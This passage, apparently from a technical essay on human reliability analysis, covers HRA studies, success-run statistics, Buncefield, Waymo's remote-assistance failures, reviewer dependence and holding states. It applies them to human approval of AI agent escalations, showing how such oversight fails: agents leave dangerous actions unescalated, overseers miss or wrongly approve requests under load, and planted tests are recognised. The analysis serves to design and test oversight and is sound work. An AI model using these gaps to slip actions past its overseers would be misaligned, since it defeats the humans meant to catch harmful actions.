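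That result is respectable for ranking tasks, but the test is lenient for a safety argument. If an operator fails 3% of the time, any estimate between 0.3% and 30% counts as precise. The lower figure would support a risk reduction factor of over 300, and the upper one a factor of about 3. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

Kirwan's assessors judged tasks for which error rates already existed. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results of a study in which thirteen teams of analysts predicted what crews would do in accidents on a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. The teams, most with a method of their own, received descriptions of the scenarios but did not know how the crews had performed.

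In a simulator, fourteen crews of licensed operators had to recognise a ruptured steam generator tube and isolate that generator. In the simple version, one crew missed the 20-minute limit. In the difficult version, a steam line break removed the usual radiation readings, and seven crews missed a 25-minute limit. The operators, simulator and basic task were the same in both versions, but the available evidence was more confusing in the difficult one.

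The highest prediction for a task was often 10 to 100 times the lowest. Many teams identified the harder tasks reasonably well but underestimated how many crews would fail at the hardest ones. No method was consistently best. Teams did better if they had worked out in detail what the crews would see and where the procedures could mislead them. Boeing failed to do this when it assessed the 737 MAX.

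The crews' results are uncertain too. One failure in 14 is compatible with a true failure probability between about 0.002 and 0.34, so for the easy tasks the study could hardly show which estimate was right. The evidence is much stronger for tasks that half the crews failed.

Most methods were used by only one team, so a poor prediction could be the fault of either the method or the team. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the two in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*. They gave each of four methods, including SPAR-H, to two or three teams and compared the predictions with the performance of four crews on an American plant's training simulator. Teams using the same method still reached different HEPs, for some tasks by a factor of ten or more. They had analysed the tasks in different depth and disagreed about which conditions would affect the crews, so they applied the same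 method to different inputs.

### The objection from context

Some critics think better multipliers would not solve the problem. Hollnagel argued in *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (1998) that conditions largely determine how reliably people act, so it makes little sense to start with an error probability for the person and then correct it for context. Engineers can measure a valve's failure rate on a test bench, but an operator always performs "diagnosis" at a particular plant, on a particular shift and for a particular employer.

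Organisations are especially hard to fit into a formula. Imagine that nine out of ten high-level alarms at the depot are false, and that the shift manager complains whenever someone stops a transfer unnecessarily. The operators get into the habit of checking the gauge for a few minutes before acting. On most days this works well and saves money. When the gauge is stuck and the alarm is real, the same habit lets the tank overflow. No operator has slipped or forgotten a step, so a list of skipped steps and wrong buttons doesn't contain this failure. The habit is also likely to affect every shift.

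Hollnagel's own method, CREAM, starts with the conditions people work under. HFIDTC lists nine of them, including the number of simultaneous goals, the time of day and the adequacy of the organisation. Together they determine how much control people have over their work, from "strategic" down to "scrambled". CREAM still produces probabilities, but its basic version gives only broad ranges. Someone in the second-best mode, "tactical", fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, and someone in the next mode down, "opportunistic", with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5. These ranges overlap and are too wide to decide whether an operator qualifies for SIL 1, though their width may accurately reflect the uncertainty.

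Defenders of HRA reply that their methods do include context. HEART has multipliers for a mismatch between perceived and real risk (4) and for a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives (2.5), and both apply to the operators who wait. Bell and Williams argue that these effects exist and that only their size is uncertain. They also think that drawing on many studies makes the multipliers usable across tasks and settings. The NRC has also compiled tables of human error data from published research, including data on how several factors combine, which should eventually give the multiplication a stronger empirical basis.

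Another argument for the methods is that leaving the operator out of a risk calculation doesn't remove the uncertainty. The analyst either omits human error, which assumes a perfect operator, or gives the operator no credit, which assumes an absent one. A rough estimate will often be closer to the truth than either assumption.

The defenders are right that the formula can account for context, but they have the least evidence on the points the critics stress most. Bell and Williams themselves concede that nobody has systematically researched the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. HSE noted in a review of HRA methods that the published information on many of them is incomplete. An estimate can still help a depot choose between two designs, since an error in the base value affects both. It is much weaker evidence that an operator fails on fewer than one demand in ten, because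 the typical error of the methods is about as large as the whole SIL 1 band. The Energy Institute calls the numerical step optional and points out that the ways to reduce errors are the same whether or not anyone has quantified them.

### Successes in a row

A site that needs a failure probability for its safety argument can also estimate it by observing how people respond and counting the failures. The data can come from training simulators, alarm records or planted tests, and the arithmetic is the same for each.

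If a person fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that an operator has responded correctly n times without a failure. A site can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p if someone with a failure probability of p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that the person's failure probability is below 0.1, the site needs 29 successes without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047 while 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052. For 0.01, it needs 299. As an approximation, n successes without a failure support a failure probability below 3 / n. If one failure occurs, the site needs 46 tests instead of 29 to support 0.1, provided it planned for that possibility and didn't keep testing until the results were good enough.

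Bridges and Clark report drills at three chemical plants, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests, and Bridges and Clark list each of the 12 alarm responses as validated for a PFD of 0.1, but the rule gives a less favorable result.

| Tests counted together | Successes | Failure probability supported at 95% confidence |
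|---|---|---|
| One alarm at the Canadian plant | 5 | below about 0.45 |
| One alarm at the Malaysian plant | 10 | below about 0.26 |
| Both alarms at the US plant | 18 | below about 0.15 |
| All four alarms at the Canadian plant | 20 | below about 0.14 |
| All six alarms at the Malaysian plant | 60 | below about 0.05 |
| All alarms at all three plants | 98 | below about 0.03 |

No single alarm had enough tests to support a failure probability of 0.1. If all of a plant's alarms count as one task, only the Malaysian plant had enough. Bridges and Clark also recommend doubling the observed error rate, because a real alarm is more stressful than a drill. Doubling an observed rate of zero changes nothing, so it makes more sense to double the upper limit, which gives just under 0.1 for the Malaysian plant. That figure still leaves out the chance that operators miss the alarm, since the card had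 already told them about it.

Pooling greatly reduces testing time. In another example from Bridges and Clark, 20 operators may each have to respond to any of 130 alarms, which makes 2,600 combinations. Testing them all at 10 minutes each would take about 22 hours per operator per year. If all the alarms and operators are equivalent, the site can test 131 randomly chosen combinations in about an hour per operator. The responses pass if no more than 7 tests fail, or no more than 3 with the allowance for stress.

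But suppose one of the 130 alarms has a misleading label and nobody responds to it correctly. That alarm accounts for 20 of the 2,600 combinations, so the sample will contain about one on average. The site would see one failure, pass the whole group, and credit the operators with a PFD of 0.1 for an alarm on which they always fail. Bridges and Clark also describe a version with ten groups of similar alarms, which needs 91 tests per group and makes such an alarm easier to find.

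### The test with 20 drivers

The same rule explains a test in ISO 26262. According to Annex B of Part 3, if all 20 participants in a driving test keep the vehicle under control, this demonstrates 85% controllability at 95% confidence and is appropriate evidence for class C2. The calculation is correct, since 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039, which is below 0.05. But C2 means that at least 90% of drivers can keep control, and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, which is too high for 95% confidence. To demonstrate 90% at that confidence, the manufacturer would need 29 drivers without a failure. A fault that only 88% of drivers could handle has about an 8% chance of passing the test with 20.

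In the BMW test near Phoenix, all 18 drivers with usable video controlled the car. If only 85% of drivers could do so, all 18 would still succeed with probability 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.054, so the result narrowly fails to show even 85% controllability at 95% confidence. For C1, the mildest class, a manufacturer would need 299 drivers. The annex accepts that a test of that size may not be feasible, so C1 is the class that manufacturers are least likely to support with a driving test.

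Testing 20 drivers once each also provides different evidence from testing one driver 20 times. Repeated tests of one driver show how reliable that driver is with practice, but almost nothing about other drivers. The rule also assumes that the participants resemble the people who will later have to act. If a manufacturer recruits its own staff and tests them on a weekday morning, they are likely to be more rested and more interested in cars than those people.

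### When people know it is a test

Tests can make operators look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary shift. An operator who has just received a card about an alarm knows that their response is about to be timed, and someone in a simulator knows that the session will probably include an accident. Both are more alert than they would be in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift, and both can shut down a simulated plant without costing anyone money. Tests can also make people look worse, for instance if an observer makes them nervous or the simulator lacks a cue they normally rely on. But for a fallback that waits months for a demand, the extra alertness is probably the larger effect. Staff at the plants in Bridges and Clark's paper suggested adding stress and surprise to the drills and testing whether operators notice the alarm.

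Tests planted in ordinary work avoid some of this. At airports, software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A company can similarly plant a deletion among an AI agent's requests for approval, as long as the software blocks it even if the employee approves it. The test then covers noticing, diagnosis and decision under normal working conditions.

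Planting requests also produces data much faster. The overseer in the earlier example received one harmful request a month, so 29 would take almost two and a half years to arrive, and the company might not find out about every mistake. If the company plants two requests a week, it has 29 results in less than four months.

Planting requests makes harmful ones more common, however, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched images for tools, as a screener would for weapons. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. The overseer would normally see about one harmful request in 1,000. Two planted requests a week raise this to roughly one in 100, so the miss rate measured with tests may be lower than the rate without them. Employees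 may also learn to recognise planted requests, for example by an odd database name, and the company would then be measuring how well they spot tests rather than harmful requests.

If regular tests keep the overseer alert, they improve the performance they measure. The company can claim the better figure only while it keeps planting test requests at the same rate. If it stops after 29 successes because the overseer seems reliable, the figure in its safety argument was measured under working conditions that no longer exist.

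## From one person's error to the failure of the whole function

The human error probability (HEP) covers only the human parts of the approval step, so a company that has measured how often its overseer fails still doesn't know how often the whole step fails.

### The chain formula

The function works only if every link works, so the success probabilities multiply:

PFD = 1 − trigger coverage × alarm success × human success × final-element success

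Suppose the depot's system recognises 90% of the situations in which the tank could overflow. The alarm fails on one call in 100, the operator fails on one alarm in ten, and the valve fails to close one time in 100. Then

PFD = 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.21

The risk reduction factor is just under 5, whereas the operator's figure alone would give 10. The table shows the effect of different improvements, with the alarm and valve unchanged.

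| Trigger coverage | Operator fails on | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 alarm in 10 | 0.21 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 1 alarm in 20 | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 90% | no alarms | 0.12 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 1 alarm in 10 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 1 alarm in 20 | 0.08 | 12.8 |

Even a perfect operator would only bring the factor to 8.5. If the alarm and valve were perfect too, the PFD would still be 0.1, because the trigger covers only 90% of hazards. The chain therefore cannot reach SIL 1 with this trigger, however well the depot trains its staff.

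The formula doesn't require the links to be independent, but the figure for each link has to describe how it performs when the earlier links have worked. If a pump failure raises the level in the tank and also sets off forty other alarms, the operator's human error probability (HEP) has to be estimated for those conditions. An HEP from a drill with a single alarm would be too low.

### Hazards that nobody hears about

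A system with 90% coverage usually recognises some kinds of hazard every time and others never, rather than missing a random tenth of all hazards. For example, an AI agent may ask for approval before every command containing the word "delete" but not before one that overwrites a file with an empty one. For the second kind of command, the approval step has a PFD of 1, whatever its average across all hazardous commands.

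A company can't calculate coverage from its approval records, because they contain only the cases in which the agent asked. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and escalates 200 of them, 9 of which are dangerous. Reviewers then check a random 500 of the other 9,800 and find nothing wrong. Finding no failures in n checks supports a failure rate below about 3 / n, so up to 0.6% of the unescalated actions, or about 59, could still be dangerous. The agent may therefore have escalated only 9 of 68 dangerous actions, which would be a coverage of 13%.

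To show 90% coverage, the reviewers would have to rule out more than one missed danger, which means checking over three quarters of the unescalated actions. That defeats the purpose of having the agent choose what to escalate. It takes less work to plant dangerous situations in a test environment and count how often the agent asks. If the agent asks in all of 29 independent tests, the company can claim at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of danger the testers thought to plant.

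### Buncefield

The hazard that led to the explosion at the Buncefield depot set off no alarm. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of Britain's major-hazard sites, describes two safeguards on Tank 912. A gauge measured the level in the tank, displayed it in the control room and was set to trigger alarms at three increasing heights. If the level rose above all three, an independent switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

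Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so its reading stayed flat while the petrol rose and never reached any of the three alarm settings. The switch didn't respond either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and had not fitted it.

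By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the tank's roof. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, when somebody pressed the fire alarm and the firewater pump started. The pump probably provided the spark. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

The supervisors had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, far more than most alarm responses need. But no alarm sounded, so even a very low human error probability (HEP) for alarm response would have made no difference that night.

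The supervisors could in principle have noticed the flat reading without an alarm. But one screen served all the tanks and could fully show only one at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors were used to filling tanks until an alarm sounded. They also had no separate reading of the flow in the pipeline that fed the tank, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

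Even if a supervisor had noticed, the last step, stopping that pipeline, was unreliable. The screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. To stop the flow, a supervisor would have had to telephone another terminal or get someone to use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

All three alarms relied on the same gauge, so together they gave no more protection than one alarm. An analyst who overlooked this and gave each alarm a PFD of 0.1 might have multiplied the three figures to get 0.001. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck.

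The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm if a reading stayed still while the tank was filling. Such an alarm would have increased the trigger coverage for this fault. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, the board that investigated the accident went further and recommended a high integrity system to prevent overfilling.

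### Shared sensors, shared valves and other duties

In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), each safeguard has to be independent of the others and of whatever caused the hazard. Chambers lists three cases in which HSE refuses credit for an operator because this condition fails:

- The operator relies on the sensor and alarm display of the ordinary control system.
- The operator acts through a valve or other final element that belongs to another protection layer.
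- The operator has other demands on their time.

The gauge alarms at Buncefield were an example of the first case. The supervisors there also had competing duties. They worked 12-hour shifts without scheduled breaks, and with overtime some worked 84 hours in seven days.

The effect of a shared valve is easy to calculate. Suppose an automatic trip has a PFD of 0.01, half of it from the valve and half from the sensor and logic. An operator with a separate alarm fails one time in ten but closes the same valve. If the two were independent, they would fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In fact, whenever the valve sticks, both fail:

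joint PFD ≈ 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055

The operator lowers the PFD from 0.01 to 0.0055, a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. HSE's refusal seems reasonable even though the operator provides some reduction, because LOPA cannot represent partly independent safeguards, and an analyst who enters the operator as a layer will usually claim the full factor of 10. Chambers mentions fault trees and reliability block diagrams as ways to model such logic outside the LOPA, and a site could use one to justify the smaller figure.

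With an AI agent, the shared sensor is often the agent's own description of its proposed action. If the agent has mistaken a customer database for test data, it will label the request "delete test data", and a careful employee will approve it. The employee provides more independent protection if the approval screen shows the number of records and the date of last use, taken directly from the database.

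### When the system is right and the person is wrong

A person can also undo a safeguard that was working. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo robotaxi came towards a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

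In this case the trigger worked and the question was clear, but the human fallback failed. The car might have stayed where it was if it had not sent the question.

Companies have argued that their cars provide a second check on such mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that seven companies, including Waymo, told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. The Austin incident is evidence against counting the car as an independent check, at least when it requests help because its driving system can't resolve a situation. The system has the least basis for rejecting a worker's answer in the situations that are hardest for it.

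### Two reviewers

A company that adds a second reviewer can multiply the two error probabilities only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If they are, and each reviewer misses 5% of dangerous requests, both will miss the same request with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one time in 400. A reviewer who sees that a trusted colleague has approved a request may look at it less carefully, which would make the combined miss rate higher.

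The THERP handbook gives formulas for the probability that a second person fails once the first has failed, based on N, the second person's error probability when working alone. Analysts use judgement to choose among five levels of dependence, based on things like how close together in time and place the two people work.

| Dependence | Second person's failure probability, given that the first has failed | With N = 0.05 | Both fail | Risk reduction factor |
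|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.098 | 0.0049 | 205 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.186 | 0.0093 | 108 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.525 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the failures, and a better second reviewer would hardly help. Even if N were zero, the formula would give a failure probability of one half, so the second reviewer can reduce failures by at most a factor of 2. The limit is 7 under moderate dependence and 20 under low dependence. The round numbers show that these formulas are conventions, like the multipliers in HEART. Still, the formulas prevent an analyst from reaching a PFD of one in a million by adding reviewers on paper.

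The company can reduce the influence of one reviewer on the other by hiding the first verdict. This doesn't make their errors independent, because some requests are hard for everyone. Suppose that 95% of dangerous requests are easy, and each reviewer misses 1% of them. The other 5% are well disguised, and each reviewer misses 81%. Each reviewer's overall error probability is then

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05

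Both reviewers miss the same request with probability

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.81² ≈ 0.033

This is 13 times the figure for independent errors and worse than THERP's high dependence, even though the two reviewers have never met. To find out how much a second reviewer adds, a company has to give both reviewers the same planted requests and count how often they miss the same ones, because it can't work this out from their separate miss rates.

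### A person paired with an AI system

A person and a machine might differ more in how they fail than two people do. Radpour (2026) argues this for laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. AI models were judged unfit for laboratory use because they recognised less than 70% of hazards in benchmarks. Radpour objects that a model with a modest score can still catch hazards that a tired researcher overlooks. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the model 70%, the pair misses only 6%.

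The 6% is a projection from multiplying 0.2 by 0.3. Radpour writes that the errors need to be weakly correlated, but the multiplication assumes no correlation. With a correlation of 0.2 between the misses, which most people would call weak, the pair misses 9.7%. If the model catches only hazards that the researcher would have caught anyway, the pair misses 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

Radpour gives a plausible reason to expect little correlation: a language model doesn't get tired or used to bad habits. But the researcher and the model share some blind spots. One of Radpour's examples is an explosion after a build-up of static electricity. If the written procedure doesn't mention anything that could cause static, even a rested researcher may miss the hazard, and so may a model working from the same procedure.

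The 6% also depends on the researcher acting on every correct warning. If the researcher dismisses a quarter of the correct warnings about hazards they had missed, the pair misses 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) = 9.5% of hazards. Radpour mentions this problem but doesn't include it in the projections.

Radpour also cites two results from medicine. In one, AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a factor of 1.8. In the other, AI tools reduced misdiagnoses in emergency medicine by 37%, a factor of 1.6. The projected reduction from 20% to 6% is a factor of 3.3. Diagnosing patients is a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the projection is optimistic.

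Radpour's main point still holds after these corrections. If errors are otherwise independent and the researcher acts on the warnings, the researcher's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to 33% before the pair did worse than the researcher working alone. Relying on the model may make people less careful, but probably not by that much.

The result does not carry over to a human fallback, however, because the parts are arranged differently. In Radpour's laboratory, the person and the model both look for every hazard, and one of them has to notice it. When an agent escalates, the person sees only what the agent passes on, and both have to notice. With the same figures:

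- either one is enough: PFD = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- both are needed: PFD = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44

The same person and model miss 6% of hazards in one arrangement and 44% in the other. A company that used the 6% figure for an approval step would understate the failures by a factor of seven.

### How many calls a person can answer

Suppose 40 agents each escalate twice an hour, and each case takes two minutes. That makes 80 cases and 160 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy 2.7 people.

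Three people may not be enough, because the requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the handling times vary widely around two minutes, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of almost 5 minutes before anybody opens a request. About 15% are still unopened after ten minutes. For the agent that proceeds after ten minutes without a reply, this alone puts the PFD above 0.1. With a fourth person, the average wait falls to about half a minute, and only about one request in 2,000 is still unopened after ten minutes.

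The formula also assumes that the agents call independently. If all 40 use the same cloud service and it fails, they may all call at once. Suppose each escalates six times in one hour. The agents then make 240 requests, but four people can handle only 120, so 120 are still waiting at the end of the hour and the next request waits an hour. After the agents return to their normal rate, the team can clear only 40 requests an hour from the backlog while keeping up with new ones, so it needs three hours to catch up.

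### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on and that Waymo halted the service until the next day.

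The news reports mostly repeat Waymo's explanation for the delays, so they don't independently confirm it, but evidence from the city fits it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that officials at a March 2026 hearing described a dispatcher who had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The cars use a different channel, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in remote requests for the delays on both. A stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

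The number of affected cars is less certain. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED gives a similar number for cars that were stuck for two minutes or more. But Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had only a little over 800 vehicles in the whole Bay Area. So 1,500 is probably the number of stops, with some cars stopping several times.

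Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the load on its remote workers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo repeated its account of the backlog to a state regulator in January without giving the numbers. None of the seven companies Markey's office questioned would disclose how often its cars request help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. If each request took two minutes, as in the example with the agents, they could answer 2,100 an hour, or 0.7 per vehicle. If the 800 Bay Area cars each requested help three times an hour, their 2,400 requests alone would exceed that capacity. The real handling time may be much shorter, and the staffing in December may have been different. But one worker for every 43 cars is adequate only if the cars rarely need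 help at the same time, and a power cut causes them to need it simultaneously.

Fortune (2025) quotes vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Staffing wasn't the only difficulty. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. A team that handles each request separately may respond to a car that is still blocked by another.

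### Fewer calls or more staff

Waymo responded partly by increasing its capacity for large incidents, and partly by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The second measure reduces the number of calls, which doesn't reduce safety if those calls were unnecessary. But in a filing with the California regulator, Waymo noted that, without an expert review of each stop, it can't always determine whether the car needed the help it received. The update may therefore remove some useful calls, which would lower the trigger coverage.

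A company that runs AI agents faces the same trade-off in the other direction. Suppose its agents escalate 90% of dangerous actions, and the overseers miss 5% of those. If the alert and the software block always work, the PFD is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The company then makes the agents more cautious. They now escalate 97% of dangerous actions, but they send four times as many requests, and the hurried overseers miss 15% of the dangerous ones. The PFD rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.176, so the approval step fails more often. The change would have helped only if the overseers' miss rate had stayed below about 12%.

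Someone who measures coverage and human error separately could overlook this, because the test of the agents would show an improvement and the old test of the overseers would still show a 5% error rate.

### Many demands a day

Suppose an overseer's HEP is 0.05 and the agents request 20 dangerous actions a day. The overseer wrongly approves one of them every day.

The PFD bands don't apply to a function with this many demands, so an HEP of 0.05 doesn't qualify it for SIL 1, even though 0.05 is within the SIL 1 band. One failure a day is about 0.042 an hour, over 4,000 times the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour.

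More harmful actions go ahead if the agents don't escalate every dangerous action. If the 20 are all the dangerous actions that the agents attempt in a day, and they escalate only 90% of them, two go ahead without approval. The overseer mistakenly approves 5% of the other 18, an average of 0.9 a day, which brings the total to 2.9 harmful actions a day.

If there are 20 demands a day and both coverage and equipment are perfect, the overseer can fail on no more than one demand in about 83,000 to meet the hourly limit. HSE's best figure for an operator is one in 100. At that rate, the overseer could face at most about one dangerous request every six weeks. The company would therefore have to remove almost all of the dangerous requests before they reached the overseer, for example by denying the agents permission to delete anything without a backup.

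## Whether handing over a hazard is a safe state

The calculations so far treat the call to a person as one step toward a safe state. Some safety arguments treat the handover itself as the safe state. For example, a company might write that its agent is safe because it passes anything it can't handle to an employee.

### Safe states, emergency operation and minimal risk

In the draft glossary of IEC 61508, IEC (1997) defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved", and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. According to a note, equipment may pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. A hovering helicopter, for example, is safe only while somebody flies it.

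IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* reproduces the definition in ISO/TR 12489, which also notes that a state safe for one safety function can make a different hazardous event more likely. At the depot, closing the inlet valve prevents the overflow, but closing it too fast can send a pressure surge back up the pipeline.

ISO 26262 defines a safe state more narrowly. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives the definition as an operating mode in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". The item doesn't have to be switched off. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) counts a state as safe if it involves no hazard, or if the system's integrity is high enough for the remaining hazards. A car that keeps driving after a fault can therefore be in a safe state.

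Part 1 of ISO 26262 has a separate term, emergency operation, for the mode that keeps an item safe after it reacts to a fault and before it reaches a safe state. The standard also defines a tolerance time, which is how long the item can stay in this mode without unreasonable risk.

A minimal risk condition is a weaker notion than a safe state. Mohan takes the definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation: a condition to which a user or the driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't complete a trip. The 2021 edition of J3016 specifies a stable, stopped condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work by Stolte and colleagues that separates this condition from a safe state because a condition that reduces risk may still be too risky. The same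 paper notes that sources disagree about who brings the vehicle to this condition. The difference matters because a car that only its driver can stop has no fallback of its own. J3016 allows either the user or the system to do it, while ISO/TR 4804 treats it as a capability of the system.

### The objection and the reply

These definitions all describe the equipment and its risk, which stay the same when someone else takes charge. When the alarm sounds at the depot, the petrol is rising towards the rim. The operator now has to deal with it instead of the control system, but the handover doesn't delay the overflow.

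Some handovers add risk because the person taking over has less information about the situation than the system had. For example, a driving system may have tracked a merging truck for ten seconds before it passes control to somebody who has just looked up from a book.

Counting handovers as safe states would also favour poor systems. A program that only called somebody about every hazard would have an excellent recorded safety performance, even if the tank it was meant to protect often overflowed.

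A defender of human fallbacks can accept all of this and still count the operator as one part of the safety function, which starts when the gauge detects the high level and ends when the inflow has stopped. The alarm is an intermediate step, like the electrical signal in an automatic trip, which doesn't lower the level either. The defender doesn't have to claim that the handover is the safe state, only that the operator's completed action achieves it.

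This reply is correct, but it means the system has to stay safe until the action is complete. At the tank, petrol can rise into the empty space above the alarm setting for 40 minutes without harming anyone, even if every computer on the site fails. An analyst who claims credit for the operator also relies on those 40 minutes.

A moving car has no such empty space, so something has to keep steering. Schmid and colleagues analysed a BMW system, already in road tests, that can do this after a fault. It has two channels, each with its own sensors, steering and brakes. When one channel fails, the switching logic must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds. The car then slows down, which reduces the risk enough that fallback operation needs only ASIL B. Normal operation and the switching logic both need ASIL D.

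The BMW system also asks the driver to take over, and brakes or performs another emergency operation if the driver doesn't respond within a certain time. Only the normal channel has a drive unit, because the car is still safe if the drive unit stops working. But the system needs a second set of steering and brakes to cover the time the driver has to respond.

### The holding-state dilemma

A holding state is a condition in which the system can wait for a person without causing harm. It poses a dilemma for anyone writing the safety argument for a human fallback.

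If the system has a holding state that lasts as long as necessary, that state provides the safety. An agent that asks an employee before deleting a database and waits indefinitely for an answer protects the data even if nobody ever replies. The employee's answer lets the work resume. An analyst who claims a risk reduction factor of 100 for the waiting and another factor of 10 for the employee is crediting the employee with preventing harm that the waiting already prevented.

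If the system has no holding state, the person has to complete the right action before a deadline. The person is then a component with a time limit and a high failure probability. In HSE's typical case, that probability is 0.1 before the analyst adds the chance of late replies and equipment failures.

Holding the system in a safe state until a person responds also carries a risk, because the person can wrongly end the hold. The Waymo car in Austin was standing still in front of the school bus until the remote worker gave it a wrong answer. An employee who approves a harmful deletion makes the same kind of error. If the hold is reliable, a person can release the system rightly or wrongly but can't make it safer than it was while waiting. The calculation therefore still includes the probability of human error, which is now the probability that the person releases the system wrongly.

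Machinery designers limit this risk by making reset and restart separate acts. Under ISO 13850, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine by itself, so somebody has to give a new start command. An agent's interface could similarly let an employee reopen a blocked task without approving the command that caused the block.

The person still contributes to safety indirectly. If every stop ended the task for good, a company would let its agent stop only in the clearest cases. Because an employee can release harmless requests, the agent can also stop at doubtful ones, which increases its trigger coverage.

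A company also has to show that the hold works. IEC explains in the introduction to the 1998 glossary that IEC 61508 doesn't use the concept of "fail safe", which may be of value when a system is fairly simple and its failure modes are well defined. A valve that a spring closes when the power fails fits that description, but an AI agent doesn't. The agent may fail to recognise that it should stop, or it may stop one process while another that it started keeps running.

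### Holding states that expire

Many real systems fall between the two options, because they can wait safely for a while but not indefinitely. Machine builders face the same problem when stopping a machine immediately is undesirable. ZVEI, a German industry association, describes operation in a degraded condition as an additional, time-limited part of a safety function. The machine may operate this way only under defined faults, and its documentation must describe the degraded operation. ZVEI says no current standard covers this arrangement.

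*When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind minimal risk conditions: that less motion means less risk, and that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. Both are reasonable on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a traffic lane on a fast motorway is a new hazard for everyone behind it.

The risk then grows with the wait. For a short wait, the probability of harm is roughly

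probability of harm while waiting ≈ risk per minute × minutes waited

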